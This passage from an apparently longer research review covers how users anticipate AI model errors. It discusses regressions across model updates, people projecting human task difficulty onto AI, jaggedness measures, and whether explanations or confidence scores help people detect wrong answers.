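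Knowing which subjects a model got worse at after an update may not help people much in anticipating its errors. *Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared two pairs of small open models on 2,000 questions, asking each question ten times. Average scores rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. In each pair, the newer model did reliably worse on about one question in ten, although chance could explain the number of declines for Qwen. Llama declined in physics and Qwen in law. But even in physics, Llama improved on about two questions for every three on which it declined, so knowing that it got worse at physics would be a poor guide to any single answer. The questions that changed in one pair were also almost unrelated to those that changed in the other, so experience with one developer's update is little help in predicting the effects of another's.

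Accuracy trends within a subject can also reverse quickly. On the 57 medical questions in Xu and Wu's knowledge test, accuracy fell from 71 to 68 per cent with GPT-5.5 and then rose to 74 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Users also can't anticipate an update's new errors just by watching cases where the old version had low confidence. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026), the old model's low confidence only partly explained negative flips, where the old version was right and the new one is wrong, and it explained less on harder tasks. Sheng and Lu also tested whether software could predict the flips. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while measures of how far the two versions' probabilities differed helped more often on harder mathematics and code. Sheng and Lu suggest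 sending risky cases back to the old version, but that requires keeping both versions running, and most of their measures need access to a model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have.

Developers can reduce negative flips during training. In *MUSCLE*, a study from Apple, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on for an updated model. Training pulled the add-on's probabilities towards the new version's where the add-on predicted the next word correctly, and towards the old version's elsewhere. This cut negative flips by up to 40 per cent, for example in an update from Llama 1 to Llama 2. Echterhoff and colleagues also want a new version that is still wrong to make the same mistake as the old one, because users may have learned to deal with it. The 2019 score does not take this into account.

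### What developers tell users

Sheng and Lu say that release decisions are still based mostly on average scores, as do Xu and Wu. Cacioli recommends also reporting a churn rate, the share of questions whose results reliably changed, for better or worse. OpenAI leaves this checking to customers. According to its *Deprecations* page, notice periods give them time to test replacement models, though the notice for preview models may be as short as two weeks.

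A model's behaviour can change even when its version number doesn't. Anthropic has said that it doesn't change a released model's weights without changing the number. But Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes its report that a faulty change to the software running Claude Opus 4.1 lowered the quality of some answers for 56.5 hours in August 2025. Kübler et al. (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, offer a test for such problems that can detect a drop in accuracy of 0.3 per cent, but knowing that average accuracy has dropped doesn't tell a user which answers to distrust.

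Telling users about an update matters because they don't reliably adjust their trust on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update had made it worse. It also cites research in which merely announcing an update helped repair trust after failures.

### The case against freezing old behaviour

In August 2025 OpenAI moved all ChatGPT users to GPT-5, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that some complained of broken workflows. Fortune (2026) reports that within days OpenAI said it would keep the older GPT-4o available to paying users. The Decoder describes an analysis of 1,482 posts from the protest, in which about 13 per cent mentioned depending on the old model for work. About twice as many concerned emotional attachment, which has little to do with error boundaries.

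When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This is weak evidence that most people adapt to a new model or prefer it, because users needed a subscription to choose GPT-4o and had to switch to it deliberately.

The stronger objection to compatibility is that a much better model can make users' knowledge of the old model's errors unnecessary. In the Marvin game, a player who knew the old error boundary perfectly earned 3.2 cents per object. If an update made Marvin right 96 per cent of the time, a player who knew nothing about its errors and accepted every recommendation would earn the same amount. Holding back such an update to preserve what players had learned would make no sense. Very accurate models also leave less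 room for incompatibility, because a model that makes few errors can introduce only a few new ones.

Compatibility therefore matters most when each update is small, relearning takes a lot of effort and the next update comes soon. A user in that position can also skip versions. On the knowledge test, answers got reliably worse on 4.8 per cent of questions for a user who moved directly from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. For a user who updated to GPT-5.5 in between, the figures were 5.0 per cent at the first update and 4.4 per cent at the second. In mathematics, they were 5 per cent for the direct move, and 6 and then 15 per cent for the two updates. However, a user who skipped GPT-5.5 missed the best of the three models at mathematics. OpenAI also limits how long customers can wait. According to its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* page, business and university workspaces move to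 the newest models automatically, and older ones remain available only for a transition period.

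## How people predict the failures of language models

Players of the Marvin game kept seeing the same few kinds of object, so they could learn the AI's errors for each kind. A language model may get a different question every time, so its user has to predict how well it will do from other knowledge. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people rely on what they know about other people, and expect tasks that are hard for people to be hard for an AI too. This tendency is known as human projection.

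### Judging an AI like a pupil

A teacher who sees a pupil get 7 + 5 wrong will expect little of that pupil in algebra. Dreyfuss and Raux describe this reasoning with an "ability model", which gives each solver a single ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success on a hard task is stronger evidence of high ability than success on an easy one, and failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failure on a hard one.

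Suppose a strong pupil solves 99 per cent of easy problems and 60 per cent of hard ones, while a weak pupil solves 85 and 20 per cent. A teacher who thinks a new pupil is equally likely to be strong or weak gives that pupil a 40 per cent chance of solving a hard problem. Seeing the pupil answer one problem changes that estimate as follows.

| What the teacher sees | Chance that the pupil is strong | Expected success on another hard problem |
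|---|---|---|
| Easy problem, wrong | 6% | 22.5% |
| Hard problem, wrong | 33% | 33.3% |
| Easy problem, right | 54% | 41.5% |
| Hard problem, right | 75% | 50.0% |

The easy mistake tells the teacher most because a weak pupil is 15 times as likely to make it as a strong one. A weak pupil is only twice as likely to fail a hard problem. (The paper's formal condition for failures has its inequality the wrong way round, but the logistic curves of standard test theory, which it gives as an example, behave as the table does.)

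Projection enters when people apply this reasoning to an AI using human difficulty. The difficulty they perceive for the AI is

δ̃ = λδ_H + (1 − λ)δ_A

where δ_H is the difficulty for people, δ_A is the real difficulty for the AI, and λ is the degree of projection, from 0 to 1. The inference misleads when the two difficulties differ. If a language model solves 80 per cent of easy problems and 80 per cent of hard ones, a mistake on an easy problem is no worse a sign than a mistake on a hard one. Someone who took it for a weak pupil's mistake would expect about 22 per cent on the next hard problem and would give up a model that gets 80.

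Dreyfuss and Raux don't call projection an error in itself. Someone who knows little about how an AI works needs some initial basis for predicting its performance, and learning about each kind of task separately would take many more observations.

### Predictions about school mathematics

To test for projection, Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured human difficulty as the share of adults who got each problem wrong. In August 2023 they gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which got 82 per cent right, while the average person got 67 per cent. ChatGPT failed about as often on problems that people found easy as on those they found hard.

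They then asked 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person had done on ten of these problems, and 911 others to predict how ChatGPT had done. Participants first tried each problem themselves and could earn money for accurate predictions.

| Predictions about | Slope | Easiest problems | Hardest problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random person | −0.65 | about 85% | about 30% |
| ChatGPT | −0.32 | about 90% | about 65% |

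When 10 more people in 100 got a problem wrong, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chance of success by 3.2 percentage points (a slope of −0.32). ChatGPT's actual success rate fell by about 1 percentage point (a slope of roughly −0.1), too small a drop to distinguish from zero.

On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80 per cent chance of being right, almost exactly its real accuracy, but they did not know where it would fail. In Lee and See's terms, their trust was at the right level but had poor resolution.

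The slope for ChatGPT could be flatter even if participants fully projected human difficulty onto it, because they thought ChatGPT was much better at mathematics than people are, and a very able solver's accuracy falls less as problems get harder. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, Dreyfuss and Raux found a slope for humans of −0.35, close to the slope for ChatGPT.

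These mistaken beliefs matter only if they change what people do. Participants rated ChatGPT above a typical person at every level of difficulty, so under the acceptance rule most of them would have let it do every problem. That would have been right for the hard problems, but on the easiest ones people got more than 90 per cent right and ChatGPT only about 80. Projection is therefore likely to make users rely too much on ChatGPT for easy problems, where they would least expect to need to check its answers.

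In a further test, participants saw ChatGPT's answer to one problem and then revised their prediction about a second problem, which was always hard. The difficulty of the first problem mattered more after a success than after a failure. Going by the fitted slopes, a success on a hard problem raised the prediction by about 13 points more than a success on an easy one, while a failure on an easy problem lowered it by only about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. For predictions about people, the difference after failures was about 11 points.

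### Sixty choices between a person and an AI

People might stop projecting human difficulty onto AI once they have seen enough results. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with blue problems, which people solved 78 per cent of the time, and green problems, which people solved 23 per cent of the time. The AI solved 66 per cent of each. In each of 60 practice rounds, participants gave a problem to a person or to the AI and saw whether the one they chose solved it. They then decided who should do ten more problems of each colour.

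| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| AI for green, people for blue | 14.4 |
| AI for both | 13.2 |
| People for both | 10.1 |
| AI for blue, people for green | 8.9 |

Someone who projects completely will never settle on the best choice, because they see the AI beat people on the green problems, conclude that it has more ability, and expect it to do so on the blue ones too.

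Half the participants were given an AI called Morgan, which had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. The others were given a "black box" that the instructions described without any reference to a person. In the Morgan group, 34 per cent chose the AI for both colours, compared with 15 per cent in the black-box group. Fifty-five per cent of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73 per cent of the black-box group.

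These figures come from only 117 people, and choosing the AI for everything lowered their scores by just 1.2 right answers in 20. In an earlier sample of 309, the black box also made people less likely to choose the AI for everything, but no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many in that sample had misjudged which colour of problem people found harder, so for the second sample they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school". The evidence that a less human presentation improves decisions is therefore weaker than the evidence that it reduces over-adoption.

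Even with Morgan, more than half the participants found the best division of work. Sixty rounds with immediate results were enough for most people to overcome projection when there were only two kinds of problem, each marked by its own colour. Ordinary users of a language model don't have problems colour-coded for them, and they often don't find out whether the model's answer was right.

### Strange answers from a parenting chatbot

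Dewey, the chatbot on the parenting site ParentData.org, matches each question to a stock of answers that people have checked, rather than writing its own. When it fails, it therefore gives good advice about something else. If a parent asks for the best brand of car seat, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one, or discuss brands of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

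Dreyfuss and Raux found pairs of real failures that parents rated as equally useless but not equally reasonable. They then showed 905 current or expectant parents three good answers from Dewey followed by two bad ones. For the bad answers, 451 parents saw the more reasonable failure from each pair and the other 454 saw the less reasonable one.

Parents' estimates of Dewey's accuracy fell 80 per cent more after less reasonable errors than after reasonable ones. Parents then chose between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles. Of those who had seen less reasonable errors, 39 per cent chose the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of those who had seen reasonable ones. Only about 6 people (1.3 per cent) in the first group and 15 (3.3 per cent) in the second went on to use Dewey within three weeks.

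Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment is good evidence that strange errors affect people's choices, but weaker evidence that they shouldn't. The researchers conclude that parents read too much into strange errors, since Dewey answers most questions well. But the parents had seen only five conversations and couldn't have known that. To show that strange errors are a poor guide to quality, the researchers would have had to compare several chatbots and check whether those that made stranger mistakes were no worse.

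### What people infer from a single answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study the same kind of inference without assuming that people think in terms of ability. They define a human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as the probability a person assigns to model f answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′.

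The researchers collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law and chemistry to logic puzzles. Each participant estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would get a question right, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't revise their estimates. A right answer about a television comedy, for example, didn't change people's confidence in the model's arithmetic. The researchers therefore used a model to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds, and collected more judgements on those.

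They then trained several models to predict from the text of the two questions whether a person would revise. The best was BERT, a small language model from 2018, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing. A method that used only whether the first answer was right scored 0.60, and GPT-4, given ten examples, scored 0.64. People therefore generalize in fairly regular ways. They were also more likely to revise after a wrong answer (46 per cent on average, by BERT's estimates) than after a right one (32 per cent).

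These inferences matter because they determine what people use a model for. An ordinary test has a fixed set of questions, but users choose which questions to ask. Vafa and colleagues write the performance that users actually get as

Σ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of the user's questions to model f that are question x, and t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A better model raises t, but it may also change h for the worse.

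In their example, Model A can do only arithmetic. Model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind.

| Model | What the user concludes | Questions given to it | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | It can do arithmetic | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| B | It can do all mathematics | 300 | 200 | 100 |

Model B correctly answers every question that model A does, and more. Yet it is right on only 67 per cent of the questions the user gives it, while model A is right on all the questions the user gives it. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the user is better off with model A.

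Whether this happens with real models is less certain. Vafa and colleagues compared eight of them, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs. Their score rewards belief in right answers and doubt about wrong ones:

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the predicted belief, and α is how much a wrong answer matters relative to a right one. A user with α = 1 should use the model when its chance of being right is above 50 per cent, and a user with α = 99 should use it when that chance is above 99 per cent. This table compares GPT-4 with Alpaca, a much smaller model.

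| Confidence the user needs | GPT-4 | Alpaca (7B) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.569 | 0.466 |
| 90% | 0.408 | 0.397 |
| 95% | 0.386 | 0.393 |
| 99% | 0.379 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models at 50 and 90 per cent and the worst at 99. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences, but all eight scores at 99 per cent lie between 0.379 and 0.392. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much the simulated users doubted a model's wrong answers. On average, they gave those answers a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right, whichever model produced them.

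The researchers also scale the score so that a model gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. If GPT-4 got 20 questions in 100 wrong and a small model got 60 wrong, and users believed the same share of each model's wrong answers, they would believe a third as many wrong answers from GPT-4, but it would score about the same at 99 per cent. The results suggest that people are no better at spotting where a strong model fails than where a weak one does, but they don't show that people would do worse with GPT-4.

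### Consultants with GPT-4

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) studied management consultants working on realistic tasks. According to Dreyfuss and Raux's summary, access to GPT-4 made these highly trained people less productive when they misjudged whether a task was beyond the model's abilities.

The study gave the field the word "jaggedness" for an AI's mixture of strengths and weaknesses. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, add that how difficult people thought a task was did not match whether GPT-4 could do it for these workers. A consultant who relied on how difficult a task seemed would therefore have had little warning of GPT-4's failures.

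All the models in these studies are now old. ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4 were the models of 2023, and Llama 2, also among the eight that Vafa and colleagues compared, came out that year. Their weaknesses are a poor guide to those of current systems. Today's best models, for instance, rarely fail the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam* on a single try. The experiments are more useful as evidence of how people reason, though that may have changed too. Participants judged ChatGPT's mathematics in December 2023, when such chatbots had been widely available for about a year.

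### Do easy mistakes put people off?

In the more recent *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (April 2026), 577 people bid to use a diagram tool. Projection predicts that people would bid less after the tool failed on simple diagrams than after it failed on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues estimated the difference at about 1 cent, with a standard error of about the same size (p = 0.161). The difference did not grow when people had seen several failures instead of one.

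This result may be compatible with Dreyfuss and Raux, although it appears to contradict them. In their mathematics experiment, a failure on an easy problem lowered people's predictions by about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one. With a 50-cent prize, 5 points are worth 2.5 cents, which is within the range that the bids allow. Bids also responded only weakly to the number of failures, so this measure could easily have failed to detect an effect of that size.

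Anthis and colleagues asked participants before and after the experiment how useful they expected AI to be. Failures on simple diagrams lowered these ratings more than failures on complex ones did, which is another sign of projection. The difference was significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.036) but would not have been on a two-sided one.

People who rarely or never read about AI also reacted more strongly to failures on simple diagrams. After seeing five of them, they bid significantly less than similar people who had seen five failures on complex diagrams, and 9 cents less than participants who followed AI closely. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so a new experiment needs to confirm it. If it holds, projection may be mostly a habit of people new to AI, who lose it as they learn that AI has odd weaknesses.

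The kind of error could also matter. Parents who saw Dewey discuss baby food could tell the answer itself was bizarre. A faulty diagram may look much the same whether the task was simple or complex, so the viewer has to think about the task to find the failure surprising.

### When human difficulty is a good guide

Projecting human difficulty onto AI would do no harm if the tasks that are hard for people were also hard for AI. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where they were. Fifteen language models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had to predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology without searching the web. The experiments came from papers published after March 2025. The models were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time, and human experts in the same specialities about 20 per cent.

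Models and experts also rated how difficult each question was and how feasible it was to predict the result without doing the experiment. Experts were right about 5 per cent of the time when they thought prediction was impossible and about 80 per cent of the time when they thought it was very feasible. The models were right about 20 per cent of the time, whatever feasibility rating they gave.

Sehwag and colleagues found that the models also did better on questions that the experts rated as easier and more feasible. A scientist deciding which of a model's predictions to believe would have done better to rely on a colleague's rating of the question than on the model's own.

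However, the experts rated the questions without trying to forecast the models' errors, and the researchers later compared these ratings with the models' accuracy. An expert who believed that AI was good at chemistry, for example, might have made less accurate forecasts than those based on the ratings alone. The easily predicted questions were also a minority. If experts were right on about 20 per cent of questions overall and at least 5 per cent in every category, at most about a fifth of the questions were in the category where they were right on 80 per cent.

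Human difficulty may have been a guide to model errors in predicting experimental results, but not in school mathematics, because the questions were hard for different reasons. An adult may fail a high-school problem by forgetting the formula or making a slip in a long calculation, but a language model need not have either problem. The result of a new experiment is hard for both people and models to predict because the description leaves out something that matters or the outcome is partly random. If this explanation is right, users can reasonably expect a model to struggle where they do when a case lacks information, but should be wary of expecting this when the difficulty comes from the limits of human memory, training or patience. Nobody has tested this directly, but it fits the finding that medical language models struggle most at the start of a case, when doctors also have little information.

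### Errors on one task and reliance on another

Human projection concerns differences in difficulty, but people may also carry a general impression of an AI from one task to another. Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju (2024) tested this in *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration*. Playing farmers, 611 people predicted how much water two invented crops would need, given the hours of sunshine, the temperature and the wind speed. They received a helpful hint for one crop, to watch the wind and ignore the temperature, but had to find the rule for the other themselves.

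Participants studied 20 example rounds and made ten practice predictions for each crop, and could see how far off the AI was each time. In ten more rounds, they chose separately for each crop whether to use their own prediction or the AI's. If people judge each task by itself, the AI's errors on the hard crop shouldn't affect whether they use its predictions for the easy one. This table shows how often participants used the AI's predictions for the easy crop. In every case, the AI predicted that crop as well as anyone could.

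| The AI's predictions for the hard crop | Small random variation in the crops' needs | Rare but large variation |
|---|---|---|
| As good as possible | 46% | 52% |
| Systematically wrong | 35% | 41% |

Reliance on the AI for the easy crop fell by 11 percentage points in both settings. Participants could earn up to 35 coins for a prediction and lost one for each unit of error. Their own predictions for the easy crop were off by 8 or 9 units on average and the AI's by about 3, so keeping their own prediction instead of using the AI's cost them about 6 coins.

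The opposite case, in which the AI was wrong about the easy crop and right about the hard one, is harder to explain by projection. Erlei and colleagues found that errors on the easy crop could increase reliance on the AI for the hard one, whereas the ability model predicts that people would have judged the AI most harshly and abandoned it for both. Perhaps participants came to see the AI as a specialist in the hard crop, and its failure on the easy one made its success stand out. The AI was a simulated crop forecaster, not a language model, so people may have had less reason to judge it as they would a person.

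A later Delft experiment, *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, used something closer to a chatbot. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people a simulated assistant that was right 30 per cent of the time when finding grammar errors, 60 per cent when planning a trip and 90 per cent when answering questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in random order, and saw the right answer every time.

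People carried their opinion of the assistant from one task to the next. If one person's estimate of the assistant's accuracy was 10 points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Someone who began travel planning after estimating 80 per cent on the picture questions would therefore expect 12 to 16 points more than someone who had estimated 40 per cent on grammar. Within each task, people adjusted their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule implies, so they were slow to correct a wrong initial expectation.

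Biswas and colleagues treat it as the rational benchmark for users to reset their impression of a model completely between unrelated tasks. That seems too strict for a real language model. The same training produces both its grammar and its travel plans, so a model that does badly at one task may well be weak in general. Carrying over a third of that impression could be about right for some pairs of tasks and far too much for others, and it is hard for users to know which pairs are which.

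This carry-over is in some tension with the finding by Vafa and colleagues that most pairs of questions produce no revision. But their participants saw one answer from an unnamed model, while the Delft participants had ten rounds with an assistant and then kept using it. People's impressions may change too little after one answer for them to report it, but noticeably after ten rounds.

The amount of evidence people have about a system could also explain much of the variation in human projection. Participants who predicted ChatGPT's results on ten mathematics problems had seen none of its answers to such problems, so they relied mostly on their own sense of what was difficult. Those who chose between people and an AI had 60 rounds of practice, and most of them divided the work correctly. The diagram tool's users had watched ten attempts in which the failures followed a visible pattern. If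 so, people project most when they know least about a system. This can be the usual situation with a general-purpose model, because even an experienced user has little evidence about how it will handle each new kind of request.

### Measuring jaggedness

Morris and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind but write in their own names, propose a way to measure how far an AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's. They first express each of the AI's scores relative to a human population:

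z_i = (x_i − μ_i)/σ_i

Here x_i is the AI's score on task i, μ_i is the human average and σ_i is the human standard deviation. They limit each value to the range from −C to C, with C = 3 for example, so that one superhuman score can't swamp the rest. The full set of values is the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is their standard deviation:

J = √[(1/N) Σ (z_i − z̄)²]

N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the limited values. An index of zero means that the AI is better or worse than people by the same amount on every task. How hard people find a task would then be a good guide to how well the AI does it, and projecting from one task to another would cause little trouble.

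They illustrate the index with two Gemini models on a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1).

| | Mathematics score | z | Visual puzzles | z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 | 0 | 64.2% | 0 | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The index falls from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved more on the puzzles, its weak spot, than on mathematics. Morris and colleagues say Gemini's capabilities are becoming smoother, but they describe the example as simplified.

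Two tasks can't support a conclusion about a model's general capabilities. With only two values, J is half the distance between them, so a different pair of tests could have shown a rise. The human groups also differ, since Gemini's mathematics scores are relative to people who entered a demanding competition and its puzzle scores to a broader sample. If the mathematics comparison were with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3, and J would be 2.01 for the older model and 1.27 for the newer one.

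The index doesn't indicate how many errors a model makes. A perfect score on the competition's 15 problems gives a z-score of 2.50, while a perfect score on the puzzles gives 1.57, so a model that never made a mistake on either test would have an index of 0.47. A model equally far below the human average on both tests would have an index of zero.

The profile is more useful than the index to someone deciding whether to accept an answer, because it shows which kinds of task the model is weak at. But a user who knows that Gemini 3 Pro solves 75 per cent of visual puzzles still doesn't know which ones it will fail.

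The more promising part of the proposal compares this measured profile with a perceived one, which describes how well users think the AI does each task. Morris and colleagues suggest that a large gap may mean that users don't know how to get the model to perform as well as it does in tests, or that the tests don't resemble what users do. They also warn that people who see an AI's most impressive abilities may overestimate how well it does at its weakest tasks.

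They didn't measure perceived profiles, but the mathematics experiment came close. ChatGPT's accuracy stayed near 82 per cent from the easiest problems to the hardest, while people's predictions of it fell from 90 per cent to 65. The averages differed by only 2 percentage points, so a developer who asked users how accurate they thought the model was overall would have missed the mismatch.

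## Explanations, confidence and deferral as substitutes

If a doctor has never learned where the readmission model errs, the screen could show, for each patient, why the model gave its answer or how confident it is. The hospital could also use software to assign each patient to either the model or the doctor. Any of these might save the doctor from learning the error boundary, provided that it separates the model's wrong answers from its right ones.

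### Predicting an answer and predicting an error

Researchers often judge an explanation by whether it helps people predict what a model will answer. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, call a person who does this a "meta-predictor". Their participants studied images together with the model's answers, some with explanations and some without. They then predicted the model's answers to new images, for which nobody saw an explanation. With h(x) again standing for the model's answer to case x, the usefulness of an explanation after K training images is

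Utility-K = P(ψ_K(x) = h(x)) / P(ψ_0(x) = h(x))

Here ψ_K(x) is the prediction of someone who trained with explanations, and ψ_0(x) is the prediction of someone who trained on the same images without them. The formula doesn't include the right answer, so a person could get a perfect score without knowing whether any of the model's answers were wrong.

In one experiment, a model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, snow or grass. Some participants saw heat maps marking the parts of each image that most influenced the model. After 15 training images, those with the best maps predicted 84 per cent of its answers, compared with 63 per cent for those without maps. Someone who has learned that the model relies on the background, and can recognise a husky, also knows the error boundary, because the model fails when one animal appears against the other's usual background.

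Another model sorted leaves into two plant families that most people can't tell apart. Several kinds of heat map again helped people predict its answers. But a person who correctly predicts that the model will choose the first family still doesn't know whether the leaf belongs to it.

In the last experiment, the model had to tell kit foxes from red foxes, and participants saw it get half of the images wrong. None of the six kinds of heat map significantly improved their predictions. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which part of an image mattered to the model, but not what about that part mattered. For example, a map might highlight a fox's ears without showing which feature of the ears the model used.

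### Explanations that persuade

Predicting a model's answers is only a stand-in for making good decisions with it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured decisions directly, in tasks where people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test.

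| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | Law school questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items per person | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| AI's accuracy | 84% | 84% | 65% |
| People's accuracy alone, in pilot tests | 87% | 85% | 67% |

About 100 people took part in each condition. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The remaining groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, this was highlighted words or phrases, and for law school questions it was a short written argument. After each item, everyone was told whether their decision was right.

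People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks. On beer reviews, they were right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for people working alone in the main study. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. When the AI also highlighted the words that supported its answer, people were right on 88 per cent of beer reviews.

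Explaining the AI's answer made people more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. On beer reviews and law school questions, they therefore did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out, which is why the overall difference was small.

Book reviews were an exception, where explanations improved people's accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues point out that most people could judge those reviews correctly by themselves, so they may have noticed obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. If so, explanations mislead people least when they could have caught the error themselves.

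The researchers also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which gave evidence for both answers when the AI's confidence was below about 89 per cent. In each set of reviews, the AI was right on 18 of the 25 below that level and 24 of the 25 above it. People agreed with the AI less often on the uncertain reviews when they saw evidence for both answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

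The confidence score alone was already hard to improve on. Suppose someone judges 82 per cent of beer reviews correctly and is just as accurate on the ones the AI is uncertain about. If that person judged the 25 uncertain reviews and accepted the AI's answers on the other 25, one of which was wrong, they would get about 44.5 out of 50 right, or 89 per cent. To raise that score, an explanation would have to help people judge the uncertain reviews better or notice the AI's one confident mistake.

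Participants also liked explanations that didn't help them. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of those who saw adaptive explanations written by an expert found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only its confidence. A developer who relied on users' opinions to choose explanations could therefore choose ones that don't help.

Developers of explanation methods also often measure plausibility, meaning how closely a method's explanations match the ones people would give. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, cite a review of papers proposing new explanation methods. Of the 181 papers that tested their method quantitatively, 62 measured plausibility.

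Jin and colleagues illustrate the danger with an example of an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time. More plausible explanations lead doctors to accept 5 per cent more of its answers. If a tenth of those extra answers are wrong, the explanations mislead doctors in another 0.5 per cent of cases.

But the other 4.5 per cent are right answers that the doctors would otherwise have rejected. In 1,000 cases, the doctors accept 50 more answers, of which 45 are right. If the doctors alone were right 75 per cent of the time on those 50 cases, they would have got only about 38 right, so the more persuasive explanations improve the result. In this example, the explanations do harm only if the AI is less reliable than the doctors on the extra cases. That is plausible, because doctors who hesitate to accept an answer may have a good reason.

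### Understanding how a writing assistant works

Explaining how an AI system works in general, rather than explaining each answer, can also fail to help people catch its errors. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to write a cover letter with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue the text. The assistant offered up to five suggestions per request, and the researchers planted a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five.

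Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant worked, for example that a language model produced a list of suggestions, which the system then filtered. The second group learned more about the system, and the researchers expected them to accept fewer faulty suggestions.

Instead, they accepted more faulty suggestions per word, and their finished letters needed about two-thirds of a standard deviation more corrections. A larger share of the suggestions they accepted was also faulty, but that difference was not significant (p = 0.084). The two groups' letters were equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

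Rismani and colleagues suggest that people who felt they understood the assistant may have trusted it too much, but the evidence is fairly weak. The difference was reversed in a pilot with eight people, where 22 per cent of the suggestions accepted by those who had learned only how to use the assistant were faulty, compared with 11 per cent for those who had also learned how it worked. In the main experiment, 16 of the 24 people who had learned only how to use it were native English speakers, compared with 10 of the 24 who had also learned how it worked. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on how many faulty suggestions people accepted, but an effect could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

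The longer video also contained nothing that could have helped people anticipate the mistakes, which the researchers had added to suggestions at random. The only way to find them was to read every suggestion carefully. Similarly, the instructions in Narayanan and Feigh's disaster-relief experiment explained why two AI advisers might disagree but didn't describe when either would be wrong.

### When an explanation makes an answer cheap to check

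The case for explanations is stronger when they let people check an answer quickly. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the possible gain, rather than following wrong advice simply out of gullibility. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, many will accept the answer unchecked.

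The researchers tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80 per cent of the time, and some participants also saw its proposed route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

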